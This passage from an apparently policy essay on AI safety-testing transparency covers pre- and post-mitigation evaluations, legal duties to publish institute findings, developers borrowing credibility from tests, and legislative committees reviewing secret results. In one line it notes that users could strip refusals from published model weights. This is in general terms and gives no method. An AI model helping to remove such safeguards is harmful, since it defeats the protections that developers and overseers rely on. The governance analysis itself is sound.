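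Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) proposed in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies be required to give approved government bodies detailed results, produced with standard methods, for each model with and without its safeguards. The public would get less information, but the rules would set a minimum.

The researchers want both sets of results because either can be misleading on its own. If a model cannot help with a weapon but readily agrees to try, it may be safe to release today, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. If a model could help but reliably refuses, it may be safe on the company's own servers, but publishing its weights would be dangerous because users could remove the refusals.

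Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards in place. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, reporting no "meaningful uplift" without specifying which version it had tested. OpenAI came closer in its system card for o1, which compared results before and after safeguards. The researchers wanted companies, at a minimum, to disclose whether a model had crossed set thresholds, and to give the evidence to bodies such as the AI institutes when security concerns prevented publication.

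The plan would let officials check companies' claims, and it accommodates the best reasons for secrecy. But the public would have to trust the government to read the full reports carefully and to object when a summary was misleading. The US government's refusal to publish even its review framework makes that trust harder to earn. O'Neill cautioned against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". To avoid that, an independent reader would need to compare each summary with the full report and state publicly whether the summary was fair.

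### A legal duty to publish

Others want the law to require publication, as it does for the FDA's drug reviews. A statute could set the rule in advance, so an institute could not offer to withhold its findings in return for access to a developer's models. An official who wanted to stop the reports would have to change the law or break it openly.

A law that demanded hundreds of pages on every model could lead staff to write dull, defensive reports. O'Neill described similar problems with references, which reveal very little when school heads and employers expect them to become public, and with consent forms so complicated that patients sign them without understanding them.

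Coglianese suggested, without measurements, that openness might have diminishing returns, so that a very secretive body would improve more from a modest step than an already open one would from going further. If he is right, a short law would achieve much of the benefit by requiring an institute to list each test after the model's release, publish a summary within a set time, and give a reason for each subject it left out. The school experiment supports requiring reasons, because students accepted decisions made behind closed doors much more readily when somebody explained the decision.

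### Borrowed credibility

A more hostile criticism is that official testing helps developers look safer than they are. When a company announces that a government institute examined its model, customers may assume that the model passed, unaware that the institute doesn't give pass marks.

A hypothetical example shows how large the mistake could be. Suppose that 30 of 100 models have a serious weakness, testers find half of those weaknesses, and developers repair two-thirds of the ones found. Ten models are repaired and 20 still have a serious weakness. A customer who learns only that testers examined a model should lower their estimate of the chance that it has a serious weakness from 30% to 20%. A customer who believes the model passed might lower it almost to zero.

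The joint reports of 2024 partly answer this criticism, since they warned readers against drawing that conclusion. The criticism is stronger when a developer mentions a test and the institute publishes nothing, as happened with the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An institute could require in its access agreements that any company advertising a test allow a public statement of which version the testers examined, for how long, on which subjects, and whether serious problems remained at launch. Companies could still keep a test private by not advertising it, so the public would not know about some tests.

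### Legislators who can read the secret part

If the public cannot read the full findings, elected representatives could read them on its behalf. Coglianese notes that officials who testify to a congressional committee must give and defend their reasons. A committee with access to secret material could also compare those reasons with the evidence.

Britain and the United States already use confidential review with selective publication for intelligence agencies. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, reads secret material. The prime minister can require it to cut sensitive passages from its reports, but the committee must state in each report whether it has left anything out. In the United States, staff of the Senate intelligence committee studied more than six million pages about the CIA's interrogation of prisoners after 2001. In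 2014 the committee published a long summary, concluding that the agency had misled the White House, Congress and the public. The work took more than five years, far longer than an AI model stays current.

Legislators know much less about AI testing. In a 2026 letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd asked for the American reports to resume and cited "reports" that the institute had been ordered to stop, which suggests that he learned of the order from the press. In Britain, a committee of MPs could not get the redacted parts of METR's report from Anthropic. Ministers or Parliament would probably have to extend the Intelligence and Security Committee's remit for it to oversee the UK institute, because the committee focuses on the intelligence agencies and the institute belongs to a science department.

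A committee could check an institute's published descriptions of its tests by reading the full files for a random sample. Suppose an institute ran 40 tests and described eight of them misleadingly. If the committee chose ten tests at random and read the full files, it would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the eight. It could then publish its verdict without revealing any test questions. This would work only if the institute gave it a complete list of tests to choose from.

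Developers might fear leaks, particularly because members of both legislatures have legal protection for what they reveal in debate. A small committee with cleared staff and a secure reading room would reduce that risk. The committee would also need its own technical advisers, or it would depend on the institute to explain the institute's evidence. The majority on a committee may also be reluctant to embarrass ministers or a president from the same party. Rules that let the minority choose some of the files and publish a separate opinion would help.

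Even a diligent committee could replace only part of what publication does. It could confirm that an institute's summaries were honest and that serious findings reached the developer in time, but a hospital choosing between two models would still need to know what the testers had found in each.
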